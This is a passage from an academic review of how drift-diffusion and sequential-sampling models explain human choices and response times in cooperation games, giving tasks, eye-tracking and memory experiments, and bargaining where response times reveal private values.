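In these fits, one boundary stands for cooperating and the other for defecting. Gallotti and Grujić interpret the starting point, which reflects any initial leaning, as intuition, and the drift as rational deliberation.

A starting point nearer cooperation and a drift towards it can each produce the same rate of cooperation, so researchers have to use response times to tell them apart. The nearer starting point makes cooperating faster than defecting, whereas a constant drift from a halfway start makes both equally fast on average. Suppose the boundaries are 5 apart, the noise has a variance of 1 per second, and 60% of choices are cooperative. If players have no drift but start 60% of the way from the defection boundary to the cooperation boundary, they take 5.3 seconds on average to cooperate and 7.0 to defect. If they start halfway and have a drift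 of 0.08 towards cooperation, they take 6.2 seconds on average for either action.

### Cooperation over many rounds

Gallotti and Grujić's larger data set comes from 169 students in Madrid, who played on a 13 × 13 grid. In each round, a student chose one action, which applied to all eight neighbours, and then saw what the neighbours had done and earned. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with neighbours who changed every round, and 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours, making more than 27,000 decisions in total. In a smaller experiment in Brussels, 16 or 18 people (the paper gives both numbers) played 100 rounds with one fixed partner.

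| | First round | Later rounds on the grid | Later rounds in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | About 60% | Falls to about 20% | Rises to nearly 100% |
| Distance between boundaries | About 5 | Rises briefly, then falls | Falls |
| Drift | About zero | Towards defection | Towards cooperation |
| Starting point | Slightly towards cooperation | Moves towards defection, but returns after each pause | Moves further towards cooperation |

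People became faster mainly because they required less evidence. With no drift and an unbiased start, boundaries 5 apart imply an average decision time of 6.25 seconds, close to the roughly 7 seconds people took in the first round. The rate of cooperation mostly followed the drift, and the starting point changed at most about a tenth of choices.

To compare the two influences, Gallotti and Grujić calculate how much of the gap between the cooperation rate and 50% is due to the drift. If 20% of players cooperate and the drift alone would have produced 24%, the drift accounts for 26 of the 30 percentage points, a ratio of 0.87. The ratio was about 0.5 in the first round and settled above 0.8 after about 20 rounds on the grid and 50 in pairs. They conclude that people start with an intuitive leaning towards cooperation, which deliberation soon outweighs.

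The first round is weak evidence for this. With 169 decisions, the difference of 1.7 seconds in the example above would be about twice its standard error, so one round of data is barely enough to distinguish a head start from a drift. Gallotti and Grujić note that the first-round choices could have been made without any deliberation.

The labels are also questionable in later rounds. Someone who has cooperated with the same partner 90 times and does so again almost at once may be acting from habit. But the fitted drift would be strong, and Gallotti and Grujić would count that as deliberation.

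Another problem is that they fitted each round as if all the players were identical. Suppose 60% of players have a drift of 0.4 towards cooperation and 40% have a drift of 0.4 towards defection, with an unbiased start and boundaries 5 apart. Then 58% of choices are cooperative, and both actions take 4.8 seconds on average. A researcher who fitted one DDM to everybody would find a drift of about 0.07 and might conclude that players had almost no preference, although each had a fairly clear one.

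Alvarez-Zuzek, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting human cooperation*, used the same grid data to predict each round from earlier ones. They let all four parameters (drift, starting point, boundary and non-decision time) depend on recent play, estimated these relationships from the first 47 rounds, and tested them on the last 58. Their predictions explained at least 75% of the variation in the distribution of response times in every round, comparable to the results of fitting each round directly.

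But the two methods gave very different starting points. Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues' published coefficients keep the starting point between about 0.51 and 0.60, where 0.5 is neutral, so players always lean slightly towards cooperation. In Gallotti and Grujić's fits, players on the grid eventually lean towards defection. Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of parameters may describe the same behaviour well, and suggest that the starting point is hard to estimate once the drift dominates. If so, its value in late rounds is weak evidence about players' intuitions.

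The return towards cooperation after each pause is more convincing because it happened both times. But each pause also brought new neighbours, and players may have expected them to cooperate more.

### Players who respond in kind

Montero-Porras, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Fast deliberation is related to unconditional behaviour in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma experiments*, fitted the DDM to each player separately rather than pooling them. They used three experiments, including the one on the grid, and summarised each person's first 20 rounds as an angle. The angle is near 0° for someone who nearly always defects, near 45° for someone who responds in kind, and near 90° for someone who nearly always cooperates.

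The rank correlation between angle and drift was 0.84 in pairs that changed every round, about 0.8 on the grid, and only 0.29 with fixed partners. People near 45° had drifts close to zero, and Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that these people accumulate evidence more slowly than those who always make the same choice.

Some of this correlation is inevitable, since frequent cooperation raises both the angle and the estimated drift. The near-zero drifts could also result from averaging. Suppose a woman has a drift of 0.4 towards cooperation after her neighbours cooperate and 0.4 towards defection after they defect, and each happens half the time. A single drift estimated from all her rounds will be zero, yet she decides as quickly in every round as an unconditional cooperator with the same boundaries and a drift of 0.4. A better test would estimate her drift separately for each kind of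 round.

The starting points are again hard to interpret. More cooperative people had starting points closer to cooperation in the treatment with changing pairs, but further from it in the grid treatment, and the other treatments showed no significant relationship. If the starting point reflected a stable intuition about cooperating, this relationship should not reverse between treatments.

### Knowing what the other player did

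In a one-shot choice, an experimenter can remove strategic uncertainty by telling a player what the other player has done. In *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 72 students each play 150 prisoner's dilemmas with varying payoffs. The students learned that their opponent had defected in a third of the games, learned that their opponent had cooperated in another third, and learned nothing in the rest.

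Players defected 80% of the time against a known defector and 70% against a known cooperator. When they didn't know which they faced, they defected 64% of the time, although one would expect a rate between 70% and 80% because the other player must be one or the other. Psychologists call this the disjunction effect.

The fits attribute the differences in defection rates between conditions to both the drift and the starting point. Not knowing the opponent's move weakened the drift towards defection. Compared with not knowing, learning that the opponent had defected moved the starting point towards defection, but learning that the opponent had cooperated did not change it on average. In regressions that explained 81% to 90% of the differences in defection rates, changes in drift contributed 60% to 65% of the total and changes in starting point contributed about a third.

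The players pressed the same key for defection throughout, so a preference for one hand could have affected the starting points, but it wouldn't explain why the starting points shifted between conditions. The shift is harder to interpret because a starting point is supposed to describe a leaning before any evidence arrives, and the opponent's move is evidence. Perhaps players read the opponent's move before looking at the payoffs, so it had already influenced them when they began comparing the options.

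Defecting earned an average of 19 more than cooperating when the opponent cooperated and 18 more when the opponent defected, so a player who cared only about her own earnings would have had no reason to predict the opponent's move. Knowing the move presumably mattered because people wanted to repay cooperation or avoid being exploited. The opponents were fictitious, and anyone who suspected this would have had less reason to care about them.

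### Does fast cooperation mean intuitive cooperation?

Much of the interest in these starting points comes from a dispute that predates the model fits. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), Rand, Greene and Nowak gave each member of a four-person group 40 units of money to keep or contribute. They doubled the contributions and divided them equally, so each unit contributed returned half a unit to every member. People who decided faster contributed more, which Rand and colleagues took to mean that cooperation is intuitive and that people become more selfish when they calculate. According to a later version of the theory, cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, so it becomes a habit that they bring into the laboratory.

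Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, reply that people also decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option. A simple DDM shows how this can make either generosity or selfishness look intuitive. Suppose half of a population is selfish and half is generous, and everyone has b = 2, α = 1 and an unbiased start. When giving is expensive, selfish people have a drift of 1 towards keeping their money, and generous people have one of 0.2 towards giving. When giving is cheap, everyone's drift shifts by 0.8 towards giving.

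| | Choices to give | Mean time to give | Mean time to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving is expensive | 36% | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| Giving is cheap | 64% | 1.66 | 1.90 |

The people and the mental process are the same in both rows. Each person takes equally long to give and to keep. The response times differ because the more popular choice comes mainly from people with a strong preference for it.

Krajbich and colleagues tested this by varying the return on contributions. Each of 175 people made three decisions, in which each contributed unit returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units to every group member.

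| Return to each member | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

People who decided quickly gave less than slower people when contributing was expensive and more when it was cheap. At a return of 0.5, which Rand and colleagues had used, the faster half gave slightly less, but the difference was not significant.

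Krajbich and colleagues found something similar in a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. The 25 participants' median response times averaged 2.8 seconds for selfish choices and 3.1 seconds for generous ones. But participants chose the selfish option 64% of the time, and the gap was larger for those who chose it more often. Once the researchers controlled for the estimated difference in utility between the options, the gap was no longer significant.

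In their most striking demonstration, Krajbich and colleagues examined choices between $25 now and a larger sum later. Across all trials, people took about as long to choose the immediate sum as the later one. When the researchers left out the trials in which waiting was most attractive, immediate choices were significantly faster than delayed ones. An experimenter who had offered only the remaining choices could have concluded that impatience is intuitive.

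None of this rules out that cooperation is intuitive. In *Fairness is intuitive*, a commentary on a similar claim about fairness, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016) point out that fast choices aren't necessarily intuitive, even if intuitive choices are fast. In another commentary, *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) define intuitive processing as a response that a stimulus triggers automatically, and deliberate processing as one that uses working memory and can override that response. Speed is at most a sign of which process produced a choice, and a strong preference can also make a choice fast.

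In repeated games, Gallotti and Grujić find that cooperation is faster than defection at the start, but defection becomes faster once players on the grid have learned that others defect. Which choice is faster therefore depends partly on experience in that game.

### Putting people under time pressure

Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by randomly choosing who has to hurry. Rand and colleagues also did this, and found higher contributions under time pressure. Gallotti and Grujić report that the result did not appear in a preregistered replication consisting of 21 experiments.

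That replication also shows how this method can mislead. The researchers found almost no difference when they counted everyone, but a difference of about ten percentage points when they left out people who missed the time limits. Leaving people out in this way undoes the random assignment. For example, if keen contributors tend to be quick, more of them will meet a deadline, and those who remain will look generous even if the deadline didn't change anyone's decision.

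*Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) finds more cooperation under time pressure in an experiment designed to solve this problem, but notes that none of 12 earlier studies by groups unconnected with the original researchers had found a positive effect. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) objects that the usual ten-second limit begins only after people have read the instructions, so they can work out what to do beforehand. When the time limit also covered the instructions, people cooperated less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, though some may not have had time to understand the game.

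*The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 experiments that used time pressure or other means to make people rely on intuition. The average effect on cooperation was positive, but there was no detectable effect without the few experiments that told people to follow emotion rather than reason. *Altruism, fast and slow?* reports an average effect on giving close to zero across 60 experiments. Promoting intuition made people more selfish in 57% of them and more generous in 43%, but most of these effects were not significant.

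An average effect near zero could mean that time pressure does nothing, or that it moves people in opposite directions. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, Chen and Krajbich (2018) looked for opposite movements. Their 102 participants each made 200 choices, such as whether to keep 95 and give 18 or keep 85 and give 21. In one block of 50 choices they had to answer within two seconds, in another they had to wait ten seconds before answering, and in the other two they had no time limit.

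Under time pressure, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish. Waiting made selfish people less selfish but had no significant effect on generous people. An unbiased DDM with constant drift predicts the opposite effect of time pressure, because people in a hurry lower their boundaries, which moves their choices towards 50–50.

A biased starting point can reverse this. Suppose a generous woman has a drift of 0.2 towards giving and starts 0.5 closer to that boundary than the midpoint, with α = 1. With b = 2, she gives 71% of the time. If time pressure lowers b to 1, she gives 79% of the time, because her head start covers half the distance from the midpoint to the boundary instead of a quarter.

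Chen and Krajbich tested the explanation by estimating starting points only from choices without a time limit. On a scale from 0 (generous) to 1 (selfish), the 56 people who were more selfish under pressure than after a delay had an average starting point of 0.56. The other 46 had an average of 0.45. This is better evidence than a fit to the time-pressure data, because the starting points predicted a change in behaviour that was not used to estimate them. A DDM with a biased starting point also fitted better than an unbiased one for 71 of the 102 people, even after a penalty for the extra parameter.

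The explanation requires a weak drift as well as a biased start. If the woman's drift were 1 instead of 0.2, time pressure would reduce her giving from 94% to 90%, because the weaker influence of her preference would lower her giving more than the head start raised it. The head start must also stay the same size when the boundaries move closer together. If it shrank in proportion, from 0.5 to 0.25, the woman with a drift of 0.2 would give 67% of the time under pressure, less often than without it. Chen and Krajbich kept the head start constant in their simulations. They did not fit the model to the time-pressure choices, because the deadline distorts the distribution of response times, so they have no direct estimate of the starting point under pressure.

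A starting bias could be a learned shortcut rather than a deep intuition. After dozens of similar choices, a person who usually picks the selfish option could save time by leaning that way in advance. Chen and Krajbich leave the source of the bias open and suggest that people may also look at their own payoffs first. *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* likewise attributes the effects of time pressure to which information people attend to first. In its first study, time pressure reduced generous choices from 41% to 37%, but neither of two replications found this average effect.

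### The same drift from different beliefs

Chen and Krajbich chose to study giving games partly because choices in them don't depend on beliefs about what another player will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, many people's choices do depend on such beliefs, so the fitted drift combines them with the player's preferences.

A DDM could fit two people's choices and response times perfectly without revealing that one trusts her partner much more than the other trusts his. Suppose that, counting satisfaction as well as money, a woman gains 2 by cooperating instead of defecting if her partner cooperates, and loses 3 if her partner defects. If she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability q, her drift is 2q − 3(1 − q), or 5q − 3. A more forgiving man gains 4 if his partner cooperates and loses 1 if his partner defects, so his drift is 5q − 1. If she thinks q is 64% and he thinks it is 24%, they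 both have a drift of 0.2. With the same boundaries and starting point, they cooperate equally often and take equally long to decide.

A researcher could separate the two by changing the payoffs. If mutual cooperation were worth 1 more to each of them, her drift would rise by 0.64 and his by 0.24, provided that they expected the same of their partners as before. A researcher could also ask players to report their beliefs, and Chen and Krajbich suggest that measured beliefs could extend their approach to cooperation.

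Even an accurate estimate of q would not show where q came from. Xin and colleagues explain the shifts in starting point by suggesting that people expect others to behave like themselves, but they did not measure what their participants expected. Gallotti and Grujić acknowledge that players have to form an opinion about what others will do, but see "no obvious way" to include this in the DDM. The models with linked accumulators or explicit sampling do represent this opinion, though they need further assumptions.

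The omission can also distort the other parameters, because forming a belief takes time. In the first round on the grid, boundaries 5 apart imply that players spent an average of 6.25 seconds weighing cooperation against defection. If they spent two of those seconds working out what their neighbours might do, boundaries only 4.1 apart would account for the remaining 4.25 seconds. A constant two-second delay should show up as non-decision time, but if the delay varied from person to person, the fit could include some of it in the boundary separation and so overstate the players' caution.

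## What players sample: eye movements, memory and visible movement

Choices and response times don't show what a player is thinking about while she decides. Researchers can learn more by recording where she looks, testing whether her choices depend on memory, or giving her an opponent whose movements she can see.

### Where players look

Stewart, Gächter and colleagues (2015), in *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice*, tracked the eyes of 54 students who each played 64 games with two actions per player. The games were symmetric, meaning they looked the same from both players' sides, and included prisoner's dilemmas and coordination games. The students received no feedback, and the payoffs were shown in type so small that a student could read only the one she was looking at.

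Students made about 17 looks per game, averaging 0.29 seconds each. That was enough to look at each of the eight payoffs twice in about five seconds. 59% of their looks were at their own payoffs, and their eyes moved most often between their own two payoffs for the same action. For example, Ann would look from the 4 she earns at the café if Ben is there to the 0 she earns if he isn't.

Students took longest in the games where their choices split most evenly. They made more looks in those games, but each look lasted about as long as usual, and the pattern of looks hardly changed. From about halfway through a decision, they looked more and more at the payoffs of the action they went on to choose. The dual accumulator model of Golman and colleagues implies a similar shift, since its player thinks more often about the action they currently favor.

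The table shows how often a statistical model could reproduce the students' choices from different kinds of information.

| Information used | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|
| None (always the more common choice) | 56% |
| Number of looks at each payoff | 67% |
| Last payoff looked at | 70% |
| Movements between payoffs | 71% |
| The payoffs themselves | 80% |
| The payoffs and the movements | 85% |

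Gaze therefore adds a little information about a player's choice beyond what the payoffs provide. The last look is hard to interpret, because a student who has already decided may glance at her chosen action while pressing the key.

### Gradual comparison or steps of reasoning?

Level-k reasoning implies that players look at payoffs in a definite order. A level-2 Ann would first add up Ben's payoffs for each of his actions, get 2 for the café and 1 for the park, and expect him to go to the café. She would finish by comparing her own two actions, which would then earn her 4 at the café and 0 at the park. She needs six of the eight payoffs to do this.

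Stewart and colleagues found no such stages. A mixture of 20% level-0, 55% level-1 and 26% level-2 players reproduced the students' choices well, but no mixture explained how long they took to choose or why they looked more and more at the action they went on to choose. Shifting her gaze to an action's payoffs also made a student more likely to choose that action, even when the payoff she had just looked at offered no useful comparison. Stewart and colleagues conclude that players accumulate evidence gradually, as they do when choosing between gambles or goods.

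This is good evidence against a single careful calculation, but weaker evidence about how players predict their opponents. In the accumulator model that Stewart and colleagues favour, the drift is the difference between the player's own total payoffs for each option. For Ann, these totals are 4 + 0 at the café and 0 + 1 at the park, so she drifts towards the café whatever Ben is likely to do. A level-1 player makes the same comparison because she thinks Ben is equally likely to be in either place. The model could therefore describe a level-1 player who compares totals slowly and noisily.

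The games also made deeper reasoning hard to detect. Level-1 and level-2 players would choose differently in only 8 of the 64 games. And because the games were symmetric, all of the opponent's payoffs also appeared among the student's own, so she could work out his best action without looking at his payoffs.

Averages may hide people who do reason in steps. In *Strategic sophistication and attention in games*, Polonio, Di Guida and Coricelli (2015) grouped players by their gaze in one class of one-shot games and then predicted their choices in other classes. Each player's gaze pattern stayed much the same across games, and differences between players helped to distinguish limited reasoning from concern for the other player's payoff. Devetag, Di Guida and Polonio also found stable differences between people in *An eye-tracking study of feature-based choice in one-shot games*, but only some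 of their participants both looked and chose in a way that fitted one particular level of reasoning.

Training can change how players look at payoffs. Stewart and colleagues describe an experiment by Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2001) in which players uncovered payoffs with a mouse. Players who had been taught some game theory made more comparisons between their own actions than untrained players did. People may therefore use a gradual process when untrained but be capable of others.

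In the basic version of sequential sampling equilibrium, players sample one another's past behaviour and have no use for one another's payoffs. Yet the students directed 41% of their looks at the other player's payoffs. Some may have cared what the other player earned, and others may simply have been reading the screen, but the basic theory doesn't account for any who used those payoffs to predict the other player's choices.

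### Memories of snacks and slot machines

Choosing between two snacks takes longer when the choice is close, even though pictures of the snacks, unlike a screen of moving dots, provide no new evidence as time passes. To explain this, Shadlen and Shohamy (2016) propose in *Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory* that people retrieve memories one after another and use each to predict how much they would enjoy the options.

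Some support for sequential sampling models comes from tasks designed to require memory. In an experiment by Gluth and colleagues (2015), people learned where on a screen different snacks belonged and then chose between two locations. They had practiced some locations twice as often as others. Their accuracy and response times depended on how strong the memories were and followed the pattern of a sequential sampling model.

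In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019) tested whether memory plays a role in choices that don't explicitly require it. They scanned the brains of 30 people who chose between familiar snacks and also judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was mostly blue or mostly yellow. Activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories of events, rose more steeply with decision time for snacks than for dots. This effect appeared in parts of the hippocampus that were also active when the same people recognised objects they had seen two days earlier. It remained when the researchers controlled for how close the snacks were in value.

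Scans can't show that a choice depends on the hippocampus, so Bakkour and colleagues also tested six people with amnesia, who had damage to the hippocampus and the tissue around it. The patients did not differ significantly from 14 healthy people in speed or accuracy on the dots task, but they took almost twice as long to choose between snacks and followed their own earlier ratings less consistently.

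The contrast between the two tasks is striking, even with so few patients. The patients' slowness is weaker evidence for sampling specifically, because the researchers had not firmly predicted its direction. Patients might have been faster because they had fewer memories to consult, or slower because they kept searching without success. Two other papers give some further support for the role of the hippocampus. *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice* (2025) again finds more hippocampal activity during deliberation about food than about visual input. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* (2018) describes other patients with hippocampal damage who had trouble choosing between foods but not comparing numbers.

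Bakkour and colleagues doubt the DDM's assumption that people add up a series of independent samples. A person choosing between snacks might consider saltiness, then price, then how filling each one is, and stop at the first consideration that decides her choice. The DDM could fit her choices and response times almost as well, even though she did not add up any samples.

To show that a single memory can change a choice, an experimenter has to bring that memory to mind. In *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*, Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017) had 21 people choose repeatedly between two slot machines that won or lost them $5. Each choice produced a "ticket" with a different photograph. Occasionally, the experimenters showed an old photograph and asked whether the person recognised it. These photographs came from 39 choices earlier on average, so the results of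 those choices would have had little weight in a running average of recent wins and losses.

The reminders still changed the next choice. People were more likely to choose a machine after being reminded of a time they had played it and won, and less likely after being reminded of a time they had played it and lost. The effect was about as large as that of a result from two or three choices earlier. Because the experimenters controlled the reminders, this is the clearest evidence that individual memories can affect decisions.

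It is weaker evidence for sampling up to a threshold. In a separate experiment with four machines, a model in which people drew one memory of each machine fitted all 20 participants better than a running-average model did, and versions with more draws fitted no better. A player who always draws once resembles the fixed-sample players of Osborne and Rubinstein, whose decision times don't depend on what they draw.

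### From snacks to other people

These experiments concern people's memories of their own rewards. To do the same in a game, Ann would have to recall what other people did in situations like Ben's, then combine those actions with her own payoffs. She may never have observed such people, or may have noticed only the unusual ones. The snack experiments make it plausible that she consults memory, but they don't show whether her memories accurately reflect how often people take each action.

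Players who sample from memory may make errors. *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* (2022) describes how choices from memory lean towards the options people remember most vividly. If Ann remembers being stood up more vividly than meeting someone as planned, she may overestimate how often people avoid her.

A player's memories may also come in clusters. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the snack choices of Bakkour's 30 healthy participants. When the same pair of snacks appeared twice, people were more likely to repeat their choice if the two occasions were close together. In the model that best described how values changed, each choice raised the value of the chosen snack and lowered that of the other by an average of 18 cents, on a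 scale from zero to three dollars. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that someone who starts thinking about saltiness, for example, keeps thinking about it for a while, so successive pieces of evidence resemble each other.

Similar clustering would limit what a player could learn about her opponent. Suppose the errors in any two memories have a correlation of 0.2. The average of n memories then has an error variance (1 + 0.2(n − 1))/n times that of one memory. Ten memories are therefore as informative as only 3.6 independent ones, and no number of memories is as informative as more than five. Gonçalves's theorem that play approaches Nash equilibrium as the cost of sampling approaches zero requires independent draws from the opponent's real behaviour. If Ann's memories all come from one unusual summer, she could recall them indefinitely at no cost and still be wrong about Ben.

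The brain evidence has a further limit for games. Shadlen and Shohamy note that the hippocampus also helps people imagine future events, so activity there could mean either that Ann is remembering people like Ben or that she is picturing Ben reading the payoff table. The difference may not matter much when she chooses a snack, but in a game she would be using a record of what people did in the first case and a guess about what they will do in the second.

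### Watching an opponent move

Players can also sample evidence from an opponent's visible movements. In the experiments in *Humans utilize sensory evidence of others' intended action to make online decisions* (Lokesh, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022), two people each moved a cursor to one of two targets and could see the other's cursor throughout. They played matching pennies, with a "predator" as the Matcher and a "prey" as the Clasher. The test statistics imply 12 pairs in the first experiment and 16 in the second.

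The researchers varied how long players had to reach a target. With half a second, players moved straight to a target and did not respond to each other. With 1.5 seconds, they hid their final choice for longer, and towards the end predators followed the prey while the prey moved away. Players who made their last change of direction later than their opponents tended to win more often.

Lokesh and colleagues modelled this with a DDM whose evidence comes from the opponent's cursor. At each moment, the cursor's position gives a probability that the opponent will end up on the right. When the evidence reaches a boundary, the model predicts the opponent's target and picks the target that suits the player's role. Its predictions were no better than chance when players had half a second, but improved when they had longer.

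Those accuracy figures are less impressive than they seem because they cover only the trials that a player won. When both players reach a target, the predator wins only if she chose the same one as the prey. A model that can guess the prey's target from his cursor will tend to match the predator's choice on those trials, even if she won by luck. Results for all trials are in a supplement. The following and avoiding behavior is better evidence that players used what they saw.

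The opponent's early movements also reveal little, because he may be undecided or trying to mislead. Unlike a stream of dots, they become more informative as he runs out of time, so a player has a reason to wait even if she has learned nothing so far. Players failed to reach a target more often when they had 1.5 seconds than when they had half a second, which Lokesh and colleagues suggest may be "paralysis by analysis". But some of these failures may have been reasonable gambles that the opponent would move first, because a player who commits early and loses earns nothing, just like one who runs out of time.

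In the second experiment, predators earned 3 points instead of 1 when both players chose the right-hand target. Nash equilibrium then requires predators to go right half the time and prey a quarter of the time. Players came close to these proportions, and the researchers found no own-payoff effect among predators, whereas the Matchers who played without feedback had shown one. The predators and prey had 150 rounds in each condition to learn about each other. With 1.5 seconds, Nash equilibrium is only a loose benchmark, because it assumes that neither player can see what the other is doing.

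### Testing memory in a game

Of the three kinds of experiment, only those on memory come close to what sequential sampling equilibrium describes. Ann observes no behaviour when she reads Ben's payoffs, and when she watches him walk towards the park, she learns about one action as he takes it. But the memory experiments do not explain where a player's memories of other people's behaviour would come from.

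Bornstein's method could be adapted to test the theory directly. Ann could first watch many strangers choose between the café and the park, with a different photograph shown for each stranger, so that the experimenter knew what she had seen. She would then play against another member of the same group. Before some choices, the experimenter would show her one of those photographs and ask whether she recognised it.

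If Ann samples these memories, a photograph that reminds her of someone who went to the café should make her more likely to go there and raise her stated belief that Ben will go. A café memory counts for 4 in her comparison and a park memory for 1, so when she is nearly indifferent, a café memory should shift her choice about four times as much as a park memory. If her choice shifted but her stated belief did not, that would suggest the photograph had only made one place more familiar.

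To show that Ann stops at a threshold, the experimenter would also need to know how many memories she retrieved and in what order. She should retrieve more when they conflict or the stakes are higher, and the last one should favour the action she takes. Asking her to name each person as she thinks of them would reveal the order but might change how she decides. *A Neural Decision Signal during Internal Sampling from Working Memory in Humans* (2024) reports a brain signal that tracks how quickly people use the contents of working memory, the short-term store for information in current use. A similar signal might help time retrieval in a game, but it would not identify the person Ann was remembering.

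The experimenter could then change Ben's payoffs without showing Ann any new behaviour. If her prediction about Ben changed at once, she could not be relying on memories alone.

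## Bargaining: when the other side can see how long you took

In most of the experiments so far, only the researchers knew how long a player took to choose, and sequential sampling equilibrium also treats these times as private. But a seller who names a price can often see whether the buyer refuses at once or hesitates. If buyers, like people choosing alone, tend to take longer when the options are close in value, hesitation suggests that the price is near the most the buyer would pay. A buyer who realises this has a reason to answer faster or slower than they otherwise would.

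### What a slow rejection gives away

Suppose a seller asks 60 for a painting, take it or leave it, and the buyer says no after a long pause. If the painting were worth 20 to her, she would probably have refused quickly, and if it were worth 100, she would probably have bought it. She therefore probably values it near 60.

We can use a DDM to work out how near. Let v be what the painting is worth to her, and suppose her drift towards buying is (v − 60)/20, with b = 2 and α = 1. She rejects the price when her evidence reaches −2. If that takes t units of time, her evidence has moved at an average rate of −2/t, which is the seller's best estimate of her drift if he knows nothing else. The estimate has an error variance of 2/t, so it is more precise after a longer pause. If the seller initially considers every value from 0 to 100 equally likely, he should draw the following conclusions.

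| Time taken to reject 60 | Expected value to the buyer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 20 |
| 2 | 41 | 19 |
| 4 | 50 | 14 |
| 8 | 55 | 10 |

An exactly indifferent buyer takes 2 units on average, so a pause of 8 would be very rare. *A rational model of people's inferences about others’ preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) describes an observer who reasons this way, using Bayes' rule to infer a preference from a response time.

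The seller can easily misjudge the buyer's value. If she is more cautious than he thinks, with a boundary of 4, a rejection after 4 units of time implies a drift of −1 and a value of about 40. He would also go wrong if he ignored the chance of another offer. Suppose she expects him to come back with a price of 55, by which time any gain will be worth 20% less to her. If her value is 80, she is indifferent, because buying now at 60 gains her 20, and so does waiting, after the 20% loss. A slow rejection of 60 would therefore suggest a value near 80.

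### Learning from people with nothing to hide

People can learn from each other's hesitation even when nobody is bargaining. Frydman and Krajbich (2022), in *Using Response Times to Infer Others’ Private Information*, had groups of eight students guess in turn which of two equally likely states, A or B, was true. Each student saw all the earlier guesses and a private signal that was right two times in three, and earned $1 for a correct guess.

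If the first two students guess A, the third should also guess A, even with a signal for B, because two signals outweigh one. The same goes for everyone after that, so a whole group can follow two misleading signals. Economists call this an information cascade. From the third guess onwards, the guesses of fully rational players reveal nothing about their signals.

Students' response times can still reveal their private signals when their guesses do not. Students who went along with the majority took 1.9 seconds on average when their own signal agreed with it and 3.9 seconds when it did not. Suppose the first two students guess A quickly, the third guesses A after a long pause, and the fourth has a signal for B. Going by the guesses alone, the fourth student should put the odds on A at two to one. If the fourth student infers from the pause that the third also had a signal for B, the odds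 are even.

When the 72 participants could see earlier response times, they were more likely to trust their own conflicting signal if the person before them had been slow. This raised their earnings only modestly when the group was following misleading signals, and not significantly overall. The first two signals are both wrong only one time in nine, so there were few bad cascades to break.

Frydman and Krajbich found no significant difference between response times that others could see and those they could not. That makes sense, because a student's earnings didn't depend on what later students guessed.

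### Buyers with something to hide

Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, studied a bargaining game in which the buyer has a reason to hide her hesitation. The seller names a price for something that is worthless to him and worth anything from 0 to 100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. If she rejects it, he can name a second price, but both players' earnings are then reduced by 20%.

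When the seller can't see the buyer's response time, he asks for 45 in equilibrium. Buyers with values above 75 accept, and he then offers the rest a price of 37.5. A buyer with a value of exactly 75 earns 30 either way.

Konovalov and Krajbich use a simplified model to examine how visible response times would change bargaining. In the model, a buyer knows at once whether her value exceeds the price but needs time to learn her exact value. If buyers with values above the price always answer slowly and all others answer quickly, the seller can ask for 62.5 and drop to about 31 after a quick rejection. This raises his average profit from 22.5 to 31.

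Buyers who understood this would stop hesitating. In the equilibrium with visible times, everyone answers quickly, and buyers with values above the price still reject it 46% of the time, hoping for a better one. The seller then learns nothing from the speed of a rejection, and the seller's profit falls back to about 22.5.

In the DDM, lowering the boundary to decide faster leads to more mistakes. A buyer therefore has to weigh a better second price against the risk of rejecting a good first one.

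In the first experiment, 90 students each played 20 rounds in which sellers could see when the buyer had decided and 20 in which they could not. Some played the visible rounds first, and others played the hidden rounds first. In the visible rounds, a message appeared on the seller's screen as soon as the buyer clicked, but the decision itself appeared only after 11 seconds. Buyers therefore couldn't end the round sooner by answering quickly.

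Buyers took longer to reject a price when they were giving up a larger surplus (their value minus the price), whether or not sellers could see how long they took. For example, buyers with a value of 60 took longer to reject a price of 40 than buyers with a value of 50 did.

Sellers ignored buyers' rejection times in the first half of the experiment. In the second half, they asked for higher second prices after slow rejections. A second experiment with 66 students suggests that sellers had at first failed to notice the times rather than failed to understand them. The students saw each buyer's rejection time in writing, with no hint about how to use it, and 57 of the 66 tended to ask slower buyers for more.

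Visible times helped sellers. In the second half of the first experiment, sellers whose first price had been rejected then earned an average of 13.7 in visible rounds and 10.7 in hidden ones. Buyers earned 18.4 and 21.1, a marginally significant difference. Sellers also set higher first prices in visible rounds (45.6 versus 38.9, again marginally significant), which would make sense if they expected buyers not to disguise their hesitation.

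Buyers did disguise it to some extent. In the second half, they answered faster when sellers could see their times. A strategic motive seems more likely than a reaction to being watched, because Frydman and Krajbich's participants didn't speed up when others could see their times. Students in the second experiment also understood the advantage of speed. When they chose which of two earlier buyers' positions to take over, they preferred the one with the faster rejection, other things being equal.

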